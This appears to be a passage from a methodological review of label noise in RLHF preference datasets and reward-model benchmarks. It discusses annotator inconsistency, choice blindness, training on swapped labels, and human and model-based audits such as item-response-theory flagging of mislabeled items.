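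If an annotator labels the same item twice and gives different answers, the label is unstable, but the repetition doesn't show which answer was better. An annotator can also give the same wrong answer both times.

### Different scores for near-identical prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used two existing datasets to check whether the same person gave near-identical items similar scores. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses reward models. People scored chatbot responses in one dataset, PRISM, and the harmfulness of prompts in the other, PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers paired near-identical items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240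 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Some of the PRISM pairs were exact repeats. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent exact repeats and classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who had no real opinion. That is plausible for ratings of a reply to a greeting. But they selected these cases because the scores differed, so the sample doesn't show how often people change their scores on exact repeats.

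The PluriHarms figure is harder to interpret because all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and by the researchers' own analysis only three pairs contain equivalent requests. In the other four, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so an annotator could be right to score them 15 points apart. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the score differences were larger than 15 points and 17% were larger than 30. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

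To find out whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency differently. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random set of the same person's scores. They classed annotators above the median ratio as inconsistent and removed them, which excluded about half of the annotators.

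This ratio may not measure inconsistency. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) generated its prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to clearly harmful. A careful annotator who gives low scores to mild prompts and high scores to severe ones on the same theme will therefore have a higher ratio than someone who scores every prompt about self-harm at around 80.

The consistent half, as defined by this ratio, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering. But if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half the gap, about 6.6 points.

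The researchers then simulated small annotation teams by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with a score of 50 as the threshold. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

The abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the label on 18.6% of prompts. But that filter flips 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, which is 11.3%. The higher figure may come from adding the 11 flips from the opposite filter, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, aiming for 64% at the three middle levels of harm, so even removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some of the labels.

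### Swapping people's choices without telling them

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone reverses their choice. It adapts earlier research on "choice blindness", in which people chose the more attractive face from two photos and often failed to notice when the experimenter then handed them the other photo.

Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference dataset. After some of the choices, they saw a new page with only one response, which was described as the one they had selected as better, and were asked to explain why. For four of the 20 pairs, it was actually the response they had rejected. Participants objected on only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

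Wu used language models to sort the written explanations by which response they described, and then checked the results:

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

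In one trial, a user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus, and the page then displayed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second response as "specific and accurate".

Only the 42 explanations that fit the rejected response are clear cases of people defending a choice they had not made. The 69 that fit the original choice suggest that many participants remembered what they had picked and wrote about it without reading the page closely. Others may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object, since nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

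Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether annotators silently noticed a swap, because an unchallenged swap would still put a wrong label in the dataset. But ordinary annotation platforms record the first click and don't reverse it. The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors. Because nobody repeated a comparison, it doesn't measure how often annotators would choose differently a second time.

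### Training reward models on swapped labels

In a companion test, Wu trained reward models on the same dataset after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the training pairs, but left the test labels unchanged. With half the pairs swapped, the training data contained no information about preferences, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This was a drop of 17.4 points for the smaller of the two models, which must therefore have scored about 67% with no added swaps.

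The last column of the table is calculated from that 67% using the formula for label noise. It shows the expected drop if the same share of test labels were swapped and the training labels were left unchanged.

| Labels swapped | Measured drop with swaps in the training labels | Expected drop with swaps in the test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 7.0 points |
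| 30% | 4.5 points | 10.4 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 17.4 points |

Reward models can tolerate random noise in training because they learn from many similar pairs. If fewer than half the labels are swapped, most labels still favor the better response, so the model can learn the right order. In a test set, each wrong label changes the score on that item.

The noise did weaken the models in ways that accuracy barely reflects. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, while halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. With 10% swapped, the smaller model reversed its verdict on 11% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because nearly as many reversals corrected errors as introduced them.

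Label swaps did much more damage when Wu concentrated them on pairs with close scores. Reversing the 30% of training pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of what both models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Annotators probably do waver most on close pairs, but someone who can't decide will still pick the better response about half the time. Wu's test was considerably harsher than that because it reversed every label in the group.

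## Re-annotation studies in which people check the gold labels

When a strong judge contradicts a gold label, either could be wrong. Agreement rates show roughly how much noise to expect in a test set, but they don't identify the wrong labels. Researchers look for those by having people relabel some of the items and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

Researchers in these audits rejected between 2% and 62% of the labels they checked. Much of this range comes from how they chose the items, so the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the sampling method. Correcting the labels tends to raise the scores of strong models, and in two audits it also changed their ranking.

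### How an audit works

The simplest audit rechecks a random sample of the labels. The share found to be wrong is a fair estimate of the error rate in the whole test set, but most of the effort goes into confirming correct labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, checking 100 items would find about five errors, and from that result alone the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

Many researchers instead check items on which models contradict the gold label, because wrong labels are more common there. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon et al., 2024) and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) both did this for benchmarks in which a judge decides whether a source text supports a statement.

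Nahum and colleagues hid both the original label and the models' answer from their checkers, while Seo and colleagues showed theirs a model's written reasoning and asked whether it was correct. The model's answer contradicted the label on these items, so accepting its reasoning meant rejecting the label. Written reasoning can help a checker find a detail in a long document, but it contains only the arguments for one answer.

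In both audits, two of the paper's authors checked each item. Nahum and colleagues' checkers tried to resolve their disagreements through discussion. Seo and colleagues counted a label as wrong only if both checkers accepted the model's reasoning and neither saw anything debatable in it. They classed items that remained in dispute as ambiguous.

Reviewers checked every item in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether AI agents acted safely, before its release. They changed the overall safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five items, but made 165 corrections to the detailed labels for the type of risk, failure and harm. They started from the existing labels and changed those they found unsupported, which probably produced fewer changes than labeling from scratch would have. Because they made the corrections before release, there is no ranking of judges on the original labels to compare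 with.

### Why disputed items have a higher error rate

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and 50 of the labels (5%) are wrong. Suppose also that a judge answers 90% of the items correctly, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors.

| | Judge matches the label | Judge contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (950) | 855 | 95 |
| Wrong labels (50) | 5 | 45 |
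| Share of labels that are wrong | 0.6% | 32% |

An auditor who checked only the 140 labels that the judge contradicted would find 45 errors, or 32%, more than six times the 5% rate for the whole benchmark. Dividing the 45 errors by all 1,000 items gives 4.5%, which is slightly too low because the auditor misses the five wrong labels that the judge agreed with. Also checking a random sample of the undisputed items would let the auditor estimate how many errors were missed.

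The judge's score also ends up slightly too high. Before the audit, it matched 860 labels, or 86%. Correcting the 45 errors raises its score to 90.5%, which is above its true accuracy of 90% because five of the labels it matches are still wrong. If the checkers review only the items where a judge disagrees with the label, their corrections can never lower that judge's score.

With e as the share of wrong labels and a as the judge's true accuracy, the share of wrong labels among the contradicted ones is

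$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

When a judge disagrees with the gold label, the label is more likely to be wrong if the judge is more accurate. If 5% of all labels are wrong, the label is wrong in 11% of disagreements for a judge with 70% accuracy and in 72% for one with 98% accuracy. A high rate of label errors among disputed items can therefore be a sign of a good judge as well as of a bad benchmark.

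In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), language models judged the labels wrong for 31.5% of flagged test items and 18.4% of random ones in Anthropic's preference dataset. Benchmark creators can also raise the share of label errors by keeping only items that a model fails on. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human labels that 36% of ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark built this way, has label errors.

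### Audits of factual-support benchmarks

Nahum and colleagues randomly drew 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a collection of factual consistency tests. They had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 label all 640 items, using four prompts, and averaged the models' answers. Two of the researchers then relabeled the items where the models' combined answer differed from the original label.

| Dataset and task | Labels the models contradicted | Share of those that were wrong | Wrong labels in the whole sample |
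|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 43% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 62% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 46% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 28% | 6.2% |

Overall, about 46% of the labels that the models contradicted were wrong, and these wrong labels make up 13% of the whole sample. If the authors' corrections are right, the true share of wrong labels is at least 13%, because they didn't recheck the items where the models agreed with the label.

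Some of the errors are obvious. In one BEGIN item, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled inconsistent with it. In a PAWS item, a sentence that turns a man's twin, Charles, into his "twin father" was originally labeled an acceptable paraphrase.

The corrections raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 83%. Of two small models that the researchers had trained on other items from the same datasets, one stayed at 87% and the other fell from 76% to 73%. These changes imply that GPT-4o gave the corrected answer on roughly 85% of the relabeled items, while the small model whose score fell repeated the original error on about 60% of them. That model had learned from labels with similar errors, so the faulty test labels had inflated its score.

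The corrections changed which model ranked first on one measure but not on another. When Nahum and colleagues ranked nine models by how reliably they scored consistent statements above inconsistent ones, the corrections moved GPT-4 from third to first and the weaker small model from second to eighth. The stronger small model ranked first in accuracy both before and after the corrections, while the weaker one fell from second to sixth.

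The comparison probably favors the large language models somewhat. GPT-4 helped to select the items for checking, so the corrections were more likely to favor it. If a small model's answer differed from a label that matched the answers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, it counted as an error and no one checked the label.

Seo and colleagues began with 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Four language models each gave a verdict and their reasoning, and at least one contradicted the label on 40% of the items. The researchers used additional automatic judges to discard cases with incomplete or faulty reasoning, which left 344 items for people to check. The checkers found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 errors by the models.

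Wrong labels make up 34% of the items that people checked and 6.7% of the full set. Wrong and ambiguous items together make up about 16% of the full set. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many unverifiable statements, balanced the two labels and left most of the remaining items unchecked.

One of the ambiguous items depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same football team. A reader who knows that both names mean Manchester United may accept the statement, but a reader who relies only on the document may not.

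After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, the scores of all nine models they compared rose by 8 to 13 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in first place, but MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact checking, fell from second to fifth. To reduce bias, they did not rank the four models that had selected the items.

The selection may still have put MiniCheck at a disadvantage. On the ambiguous items, with their original labels, MiniCheck scored 30.9 and OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4, both far below random guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest this happened because ambiguous cases are labeled differently across benchmarks. A simpler explanation is that each item was selected because a strong language model had contradicted its label, and other language models tend to give the same answer as that model. Removing the items therefore helped o1 more than MiniCheck.

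The scores are averages of F1 for the two labels, but treating them as accuracy gives a rough idea of what caused the change in ranking. Removing the ambiguous items would by itself have put o1 about a point ahead of MiniCheck. Two other models overtook MiniCheck only after the label corrections, and one of them leads by half a point, which could easily be chance.

### Audits of preference data

Preference pairs are harder to audit because there is often no source text to check the labels against. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, produced an early cleaned version of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. They relabeled the dataset with GPT-4, which chose between the two responses in each pair four times. The three postgraduates they hired compared and scored model responses but did not relabel the dataset.

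GPT-4 agreed with the original label in at least three of its four attempts on 68% of the training pairs, and chose the other response at least three times on 27%. Liu and colleagues kept both groups and removed the remaining 5%, which included pairs with identical or empty responses, pairs where the preferred response was toxic, and pairs on which GPT-4 was evenly split.

The 27% is not an estimate of the share of labels that are wrong. Two people often disagree on a similar share of preference pairs, and four runs of GPT-4 are not four independent opinions. GPT-4's task also differed from the original labeling task, because the dataset has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness but the researchers told GPT-4 to value both equally. The prompt always listed the originally preferred response first, so if GPT-4 tended to favor one position, that would have affected the result.

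Liu and colleagues tested ten reward models on the cleaned data but didn't report comparable scores on the original labels, so their results don't show whether the cleaning changed the models' ranking. The study is useful mainly for finding obvious defects, such as the 548 training pairs in which both responses were identical.

A small human check of RewardBench, a widely used reward-model benchmark with 2,985 preference pairs, was much more reassuring. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) took 50 of the pairs that their ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three senior doctoral students specializing in language processing labeled each pair, and their majority vote matched the gold label on 49 of the 50 (98%).

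This is good evidence that most of the models' errors on these pairs were real. But with only 50 pairs, the share of wrong labels among such items could plausibly be as high as 11%. Ahrabian and colleagues don't report whether the students could see the existing labels, which might have influenced their judgments. The researchers did not correct the benchmark or recalculate any scores, but changing one label would move a model's overall accuracy by only about 0.03 points.

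The low error rate also fits the calculation above. The reward models in the study were fairly small and made many mistakes, so label errors would account for a small share of their disagreements with the benchmark. The check could not find wrong labels that the models agreed with, and it does not rule out errors elsewhere in RewardBench. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which used models to find suspicious items, gives an example in which the user asks the AI to play a mountain climber on Everest and the preferred response begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions.

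Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid such errors by using verifiable labels. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built 350 response pairs from exam, reasoning, math and coding problems with known answers, each with one correct and one incorrect response. They had both an automatic checker and a language model grade the responses, and discarded those on which the two disagreed. They inspected the disagreements by hand and found that formatting problems had caused them. This process might miss a mistake in the original answer key.

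For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used different labeling methods in each of six categories. People verified every item in two categories, math and questions with several correct answers, which together make up about 15% of the benchmark. In the factuality category, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude to judge which responses were accurate and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. The remaining labels could still be wrong where both models made the same mistake, so this category is a good candidate for a human audit.

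### Whether re-annotators are just another opinion

One objection to re-annotation is that it replaces one fallible opinion with another. If the original annotators and the checkers make independent errors at the same rate on yes-or-no items, the original label is right in half of the cases where they disagree. Replacing every label with the checker's would then leave the error rate unchanged.

When the checkers' labels replace the original ones, the error rate among the checked items becomes the checkers' own error rate. An audit therefore improves the labels only if the checkers are wrong less often than the original labels. This is easier on disputed items, where many of the original labels are wrong, although checkers are also likely to make more mistakes there because the items are harder.

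The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study seem to have met this condition. They agreed on 75.7% of the items before discussing them. If their errors were independent and equally common on every item, each expert was wrong about 14% of the time. That is far below the 46% of disputed labels that they eventually rejected, so even one expert working alone would probably have improved the labels.

The checkers' expertise matters. Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. The workers agreed little with each other (kappa = 0.074), and their majority labels matched the experts' final labels little better than chance. Using these workers to check the gold labels would have made the datasets worse. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers are especially unreliable on difficult technical questions, where they may prefer the longer or more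 plausible-sounding answer.

Written reasons let others check the annotators' work. Nahum and colleagues required each crowd worker to explain their answer and rejected 1,163 submissions, nearly half of the total, often because the explanation was copied from the text or contradicted the chosen label. Reasons also let outsiders judge a correction without having to trust the experts. For example, anyone who reads the passage about Hillary Clinton can see that the original label was wrong.

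Discussion can correct oversights as well. Nahum and colleagues' experts raised their agreement from 75.7% to 93.2% by discussing their disagreements. In 69% of the changes, an expert switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because the other had noticed a contradiction that the first had missed. If they had only been compromising, the changes would probably have gone in both directions about equally often. Still, higher agreement after a discussion is not independent evidence of accuracy, since one person may simply have persuaded the other.

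These safeguards work best when people can settle a dispute by checking the source text or a known answer. They help much less with matters of taste, such as the necklace pair, where another annotator's vote would not show that anyone had made a mistake.

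## Audits in which models search for wrong labels

In Nahum and colleagues' audit, two experts relabeled about 180 items by hand. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, by comparison, has more than 160,000 training pairs. Models can read all of them in hours, so researchers increasingly use models to search for suspicious labels. In the largest audits, other models then decide which of those labels are wrong. Model-based audits have found many clear errors, but they can also count a label as wrong mainly because models disagree with it.

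### Votes among reward models

The vote among ten reward models that uncovered the "That's a tough one" label was an early version of this kind of audit. Wang and colleagues averaged the ten models' score gaps for each HH-RLHF training pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though every model had been trained on those labels.

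Because a single wrong label barely changes what a reward model learns, the vote in effect compares one human label with the pattern in thousands of others. But the ten models learned from the same data and probably make many of the same mistakes. They may also contradict a correct label because they never learned to detect what made the preferred response better, such as an accurate date.

Wang and colleagues tested the vote by having GPT-4 label a separate validation set. They sorted the pairs by average gap and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of those with the most negative gaps.

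The researchers also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Training on pairs from the lowest fifth of the ranking lowered accuracy, and training on the next fifth produced models that were right about half the time. They measured accuracy on validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned, so these results also depend partly on GPT-4's judgments.

### What an estimate of 39% noise counts

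Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give a much higher figure for HH-RLHF, an estimated noise rate of 38.97%. They used Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags labels conflicting with a classifier's confident predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples.

The 321,600 samples seem to be single responses, each marked as preferred or rejected, because HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, half that number. Suppose an annotator compares two good answers and correctly rejects the slightly weaker one. A classifier that sees only the rejected answer may confidently predict "preferred" because the answer resembles good answers elsewhere in the data, and Cleanlab would then flag the correct label as an error.

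The estimates for four other datasets fit this explanation. In three of them, each response has its own rating, and the estimated noise rates range from 1.4% to 6.1%. The estimate is 47.8% for the fourth, SHP, which consists of comparisons based on Reddit votes. It seems more likely that a classifier can barely predict these labels from single responses than that nearly half of them are wrong.

A low estimate doesn't prove that labels are good either. UltraFeedback has an estimate of 6.1%, but a language model produced its ratings. If that model made the same mistake consistently, a classifier would learn to predict the mistake, and Cleanlab would not flag it.

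Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flagged samples. They use Cleanlab's estimate to set how much data their training method should ignore, which doesn't require every flagged label to be wrong. The 39% figure is not usable as an estimate of the share of HH-RLHF pairs that have the wrong response marked as better.

### Fitting a curve to each item

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer searched for errors in test sets. They collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, including six reward models, on 20,986 items. Four of the test sets were judge benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models value accurate content over attractive presentation. The other three contained factual multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level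 science, and versions of the math tests MATH and GSM8K.

If a gold label is correct, strong models should match it more often than weak models do. If the strong models match it less often, the label is suspect. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams, makes this comparison precise by estimating the ability of each test taker and several properties of each question. Land and Bikel used a version in which the chance that a model matches the gold label is

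$$P(\text{match}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the curve changes with ability. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, for example by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. This ceiling applies to a single item, unlike the accuracy ceiling of a whole test.

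Land and Bikel first removed 137 items on which the models' most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the models except the reward models gave the same answer. This left 19,164 items on which the models gave different answers. To estimate the models' ability, they used only the 16,300 items on which generally accurate models tended to do better than less accurate ones, which kept most of the suspicious labels from distorting the ability scale.

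They then fitted two curves to each item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0. In the first case, the chance of a match rises toward 100% as ability increases. In the second, it falls toward zero. For a pair of responses where a very weak model guesses (c = 0.5) and the steepness a is 1, the two curves give these chances of matching the gold label:

| Model's ability | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 0 |
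|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the item's difficulty | 56% | 44% |
| Equal to the item's difficulty | 75% | 25% |
| 2 units above the item's difficulty | 94% | 6% |

Finally, Land and Bikel calculated which curve made the models' actual answers to each item more likely. They flagged the 874 items (4.6%) where this was the curve with a ceiling of 0.

Estimating the ceiling directly and flagging items where it is low would be simpler, but most of the estimates are almost exactly 1, which makes it hard to rank items by how likely they are to be mislabeled. The fitting procedure also sometimes converges to a poor solution. One mislabeled item in RewardBench 2 received an estimated ceiling of 0.73, although its answers clearly follow a falling curve.

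### How many flagged labels were wrong

Land and Bikel tested the method against verdicts from GPT-5.4 because reviewing about 20,000 items by hand was impractical. For each item, GPT-5.4 read the reasoning of up to three models that supported the gold label and up to three that supported the leading alternative. It then classified the label as correct, wrong or subjective (both answers were acceptable). Land and Bikel treated every GPQA label as correct because the questions require expert knowledge.

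By these verdicts, 81% of the 874 flagged items were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabeled, not counting items that GPT-5.4 considered subjective.

The 81% of flagged items comes to about 710 and the 3% of unflagged items to around 550, so the method found a little over half of the items that GPT-5.4 judged faulty.

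Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models contradict the gold label is much simpler than fitting curves and works nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200 compared with 95% for the fitted curves. Counting disagreement among all the models gives only 73.5%, so most of the useful information evidently comes from the strongest models. But a handful of models is not enough to fit the curves well. Precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 71% with seven models instead of 114.

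### Where the wrong labels came from

Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves. The most common problem was a mechanical rule for choosing the gold label. For the chat items in RM-Bench, the benchmark's creators took a good response from GPT-4o and made a worse one by inserting factual errors. They then wrote short and long versions of both. In the hardest pairs, the good response is very short and the flawed one is long.

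In one of these pairs, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The preferred response only restates the task in a single sentence, while the rejected one contains working code. The rule counts the restatement as correct because nobody inserted an error into it, even though it is useless to the user.

Other errors came from older datasets. A JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path before it hits the ground. The original calculus problem had the correct answer, 209.1 meters. When the creators of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro turned it into a multiple-choice question, the answer key listed 198.7 meters, and the mistake carried over into JudgeBench. Its "correct" response gives 198.7 and its "incorrect" one gives 202.7, so a judge that works out the right answer has no correct response to choose.

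Some items have no single best answer. One RewardBench pair consists of two slogans for an environmental charity, "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" and a more poetic alternative. Another item, from the MATH set, lists the same answer twice.

Few of the gold labels in these benchmarks are simply an annotator's choice. The table gives some examples, with the share of items that the curves flagged after filtering:

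| Items | How the creators chose the gold label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | The response without inserted errors, checked by people | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program tested whether responses met a constraint | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | An exam answer key | 14% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Two language models agreed on which responses were accurate | 10% |
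| RewardBench, reasoning | Tests of computer code and reference solutions in math | Under 1% |

Human agreement rates are of little use for estimating errors of this kind. An answer key or a program gives one label per item, which leaves no disagreement to measure, so a team can't use the formulas for annotators to calculate the accuracy ceiling. The team needs to know how often the key or program picks the wrong response. Human checks during construction don't guarantee a low error rate either, since people verified the RM-Bench chat items before release.

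### A reward model that matched the wrong labels

Wrong labels lower some models' scores more than others. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the detected wrong labels on the judge benchmarks, while the other reward models matched 38%. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a difference of this size would give the model a 2-point advantage in measured accuracy, which correcting the labels would remove.

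The model may have seen the test items in training. Its developers used 40 million preference pairs drawn from public datasets, some of which overlap with the sources of these benchmarks. Or the developers may have chosen their training data and model versions in ways that favored a high benchmark score. Land and Bikel could not test either explanation directly because the developers have not released the training data. A model could also match wrong labels without either of these having happened, for example by learning the same crude rule that produced them.

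### Comparing a label with its neighbors

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Yunting Song and colleagues at Google searched HH-RLHF for labels that conflict with those of similar pairs. For each pair, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They showed the language model Qwen3.5-9B the conversation and both responses, and recorded the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. They then repeated the test 15 times, each time adding one of the similar pairs and its human label as an example.

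The suspicion score compares the average change these examples cause in the log of the probability with the changes for neighboring pairs. An unusually large change in either direction makes a label suspicious. A large fall means the label looked plausible without the examples but conflicts with how annotators labeled similar pairs. A large rise usually means the model gave the label a very low probability at first and the examples only partly corrected that, so rises are closer to ordinary disagreement between a model and an annotator.

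On the test split, Song and colleagues flagged the 450 most extreme of 8,552 pairs. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each flagged pair with the neighbor that lowered its probability the most and to check whether either label was objectively wrong. In one flagged pair, a user who had been drinking asked about driving home, and the annotator preferred a response that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that recommended taking the bus. In the neighboring pair, the annotator preferred a refusal to help someone escape a drunk-driving charge.

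Gemini rejected 31.5% of the flagged labels and 18.4% of random ones, so errors were about 1.7 times as common among the flagged labels. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in total, but around 50 of them were in pairs neighboring the flagged ones.

The researchers then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. All three models agreed on whether a pair contained an error only 48% of the time. At least two models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

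Many of the 191 errors depend on which model made the decision. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how readily each model calls a label wrong, and the three models did find errors at different rates, in 38%, 35% and 25% of pairs. But if that were the only difference, every error found by one model would also be found by the models with higher rates, and all three would agree on about 87% of pairs. In fact, agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is at most about 0.3 between any two models.

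### Why correcting the test changed accuracy so little

Song and colleagues also measured how the corrections affect a model's score. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the original training pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The trained model can still rank two responses. Its rankings matched 68.45% of the original test labels, and 69.18% after the researchers corrected the test.

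The repair reversed 142 labels, or 1.7% of the test, and removed the other 49 pairs that Gemini had marked as errors. Reversing the labels could raise any model's score by at most 1.7 points, and only if the model had disagreed with all 142. This model matched 44 of them before the reversal and 98 afterwards, a net gain of 54 items, or about 0.6 points. Removing the 49 pairs added the remaining 0.1 points.

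The audit also left most of the suspected errors in place. It found 191, but the test would contain almost 1,600 if 18.4% of its labels were wrong, as Gemini's verdicts on random pairs suggest. Reversing all the wrong labels would raise the model's score by about 7 points, assuming the model agreed with the new labels as often as it did on the 142 reversed pairs. A perfect judge would score about 82% on the original labels. These estimates depend on Gemini being right about the random pairs, and the poor agreement between the three models is a reason to doubt that it was.

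### The circularity objection

In both 2026 benchmark audits, models help select suspicious labels, and models then decide whether those labels are wrong. If the models share a mistake, the second step will confirm it.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 wrong labels, and 30 correct labels that strong models reject because they all prefer long answers. An audit flags all 50. A model with the same preference then reviews them and rejects 18 of the wrong labels and 24 of the correct ones. The audit's measured precision would be 84% (42 of 50), although only 40% of the flagged labels are wrong. Adding more models doesn't help if they have the same preference. Land and Bikel found that removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed their ranking of suspicious items, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out shared biases.

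This problem is most likely in RM-Bench, which provided about half of the items and 596 of the 874 flags. Its hard pairs test whether a judge prefers a long, well-presented answer to a short, accurate one, so a judge with this weakness will contradict the gold label on those pairs. In some of them the label is indefensible, as with the missing computer program, but others are less clear. One question asks why time seems to slow down in dangerous situations. The preferred response lists six factors in a sentence, while the rejected one explains each factor but has the heading "Reduced awareness" instead of "Heightened awareness". Land and Bikel consider the label wrong, but someone who cares most about accuracy could reasonably defend it.

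The results on GPQA also call for caution. Experts wrote these questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly before it entered the set. The curves still flagged 6 of 165 items, or 3.6%, not far below the 4.6% for all items. Land and Bikel think that strong models tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer on these questions. If so, their method can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard question with a plausible wrong answer.

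Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For example, anyone who knows calculus can check the length of the prey's path. Land and Bikel also inspected the 27 items on which every model except the reward models contradicted the gold label, and judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other 5 subjective. But they knew that the models had rejected these labels, and several of the items are RM-Bench pairs where the short response is accurate but lacks detail.

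Song and colleagues tested Gemini's corrections against the original human labels. They corrected suspected errors in the training data, retrained the model and measured its accuracy on the uncorrected test split. If Gemini had mostly been replacing good labels with its own preferences, accuracy should have fallen, but it rose from 68.45% to 68.96% in one run and 68.55% in another. This is mildly reassuring, but the gains are too small to show that most of the corrections were right.

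Their training results also show that the suspected errors conflict with what the model learned from the other human labels. After training on the original data, the model matched only 41% of the labels that Gemini had marked as errors, compared with 71% of ordinary labels, although it had seen both kinds in training. The marked labels could be mistakes, or they could come from annotators with less common preferences.

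Researchers can use the same kind of conflict to find errors made by models. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and looked for pairs where its scores contradicted those labels. They treated human labels as the truth, so they counted a conflict as a likely mistake by GPT-4o. They automatically reversed the labels in the most extreme cases and used human labels for some of the others. With human labels for only 6% to 7% of the data, their reward models performed almost as well as those trained entirely on human labels. A conflict shows only that a label doesn't fit the pattern the reward model learned, so someone still has to check whether that pattern is right.

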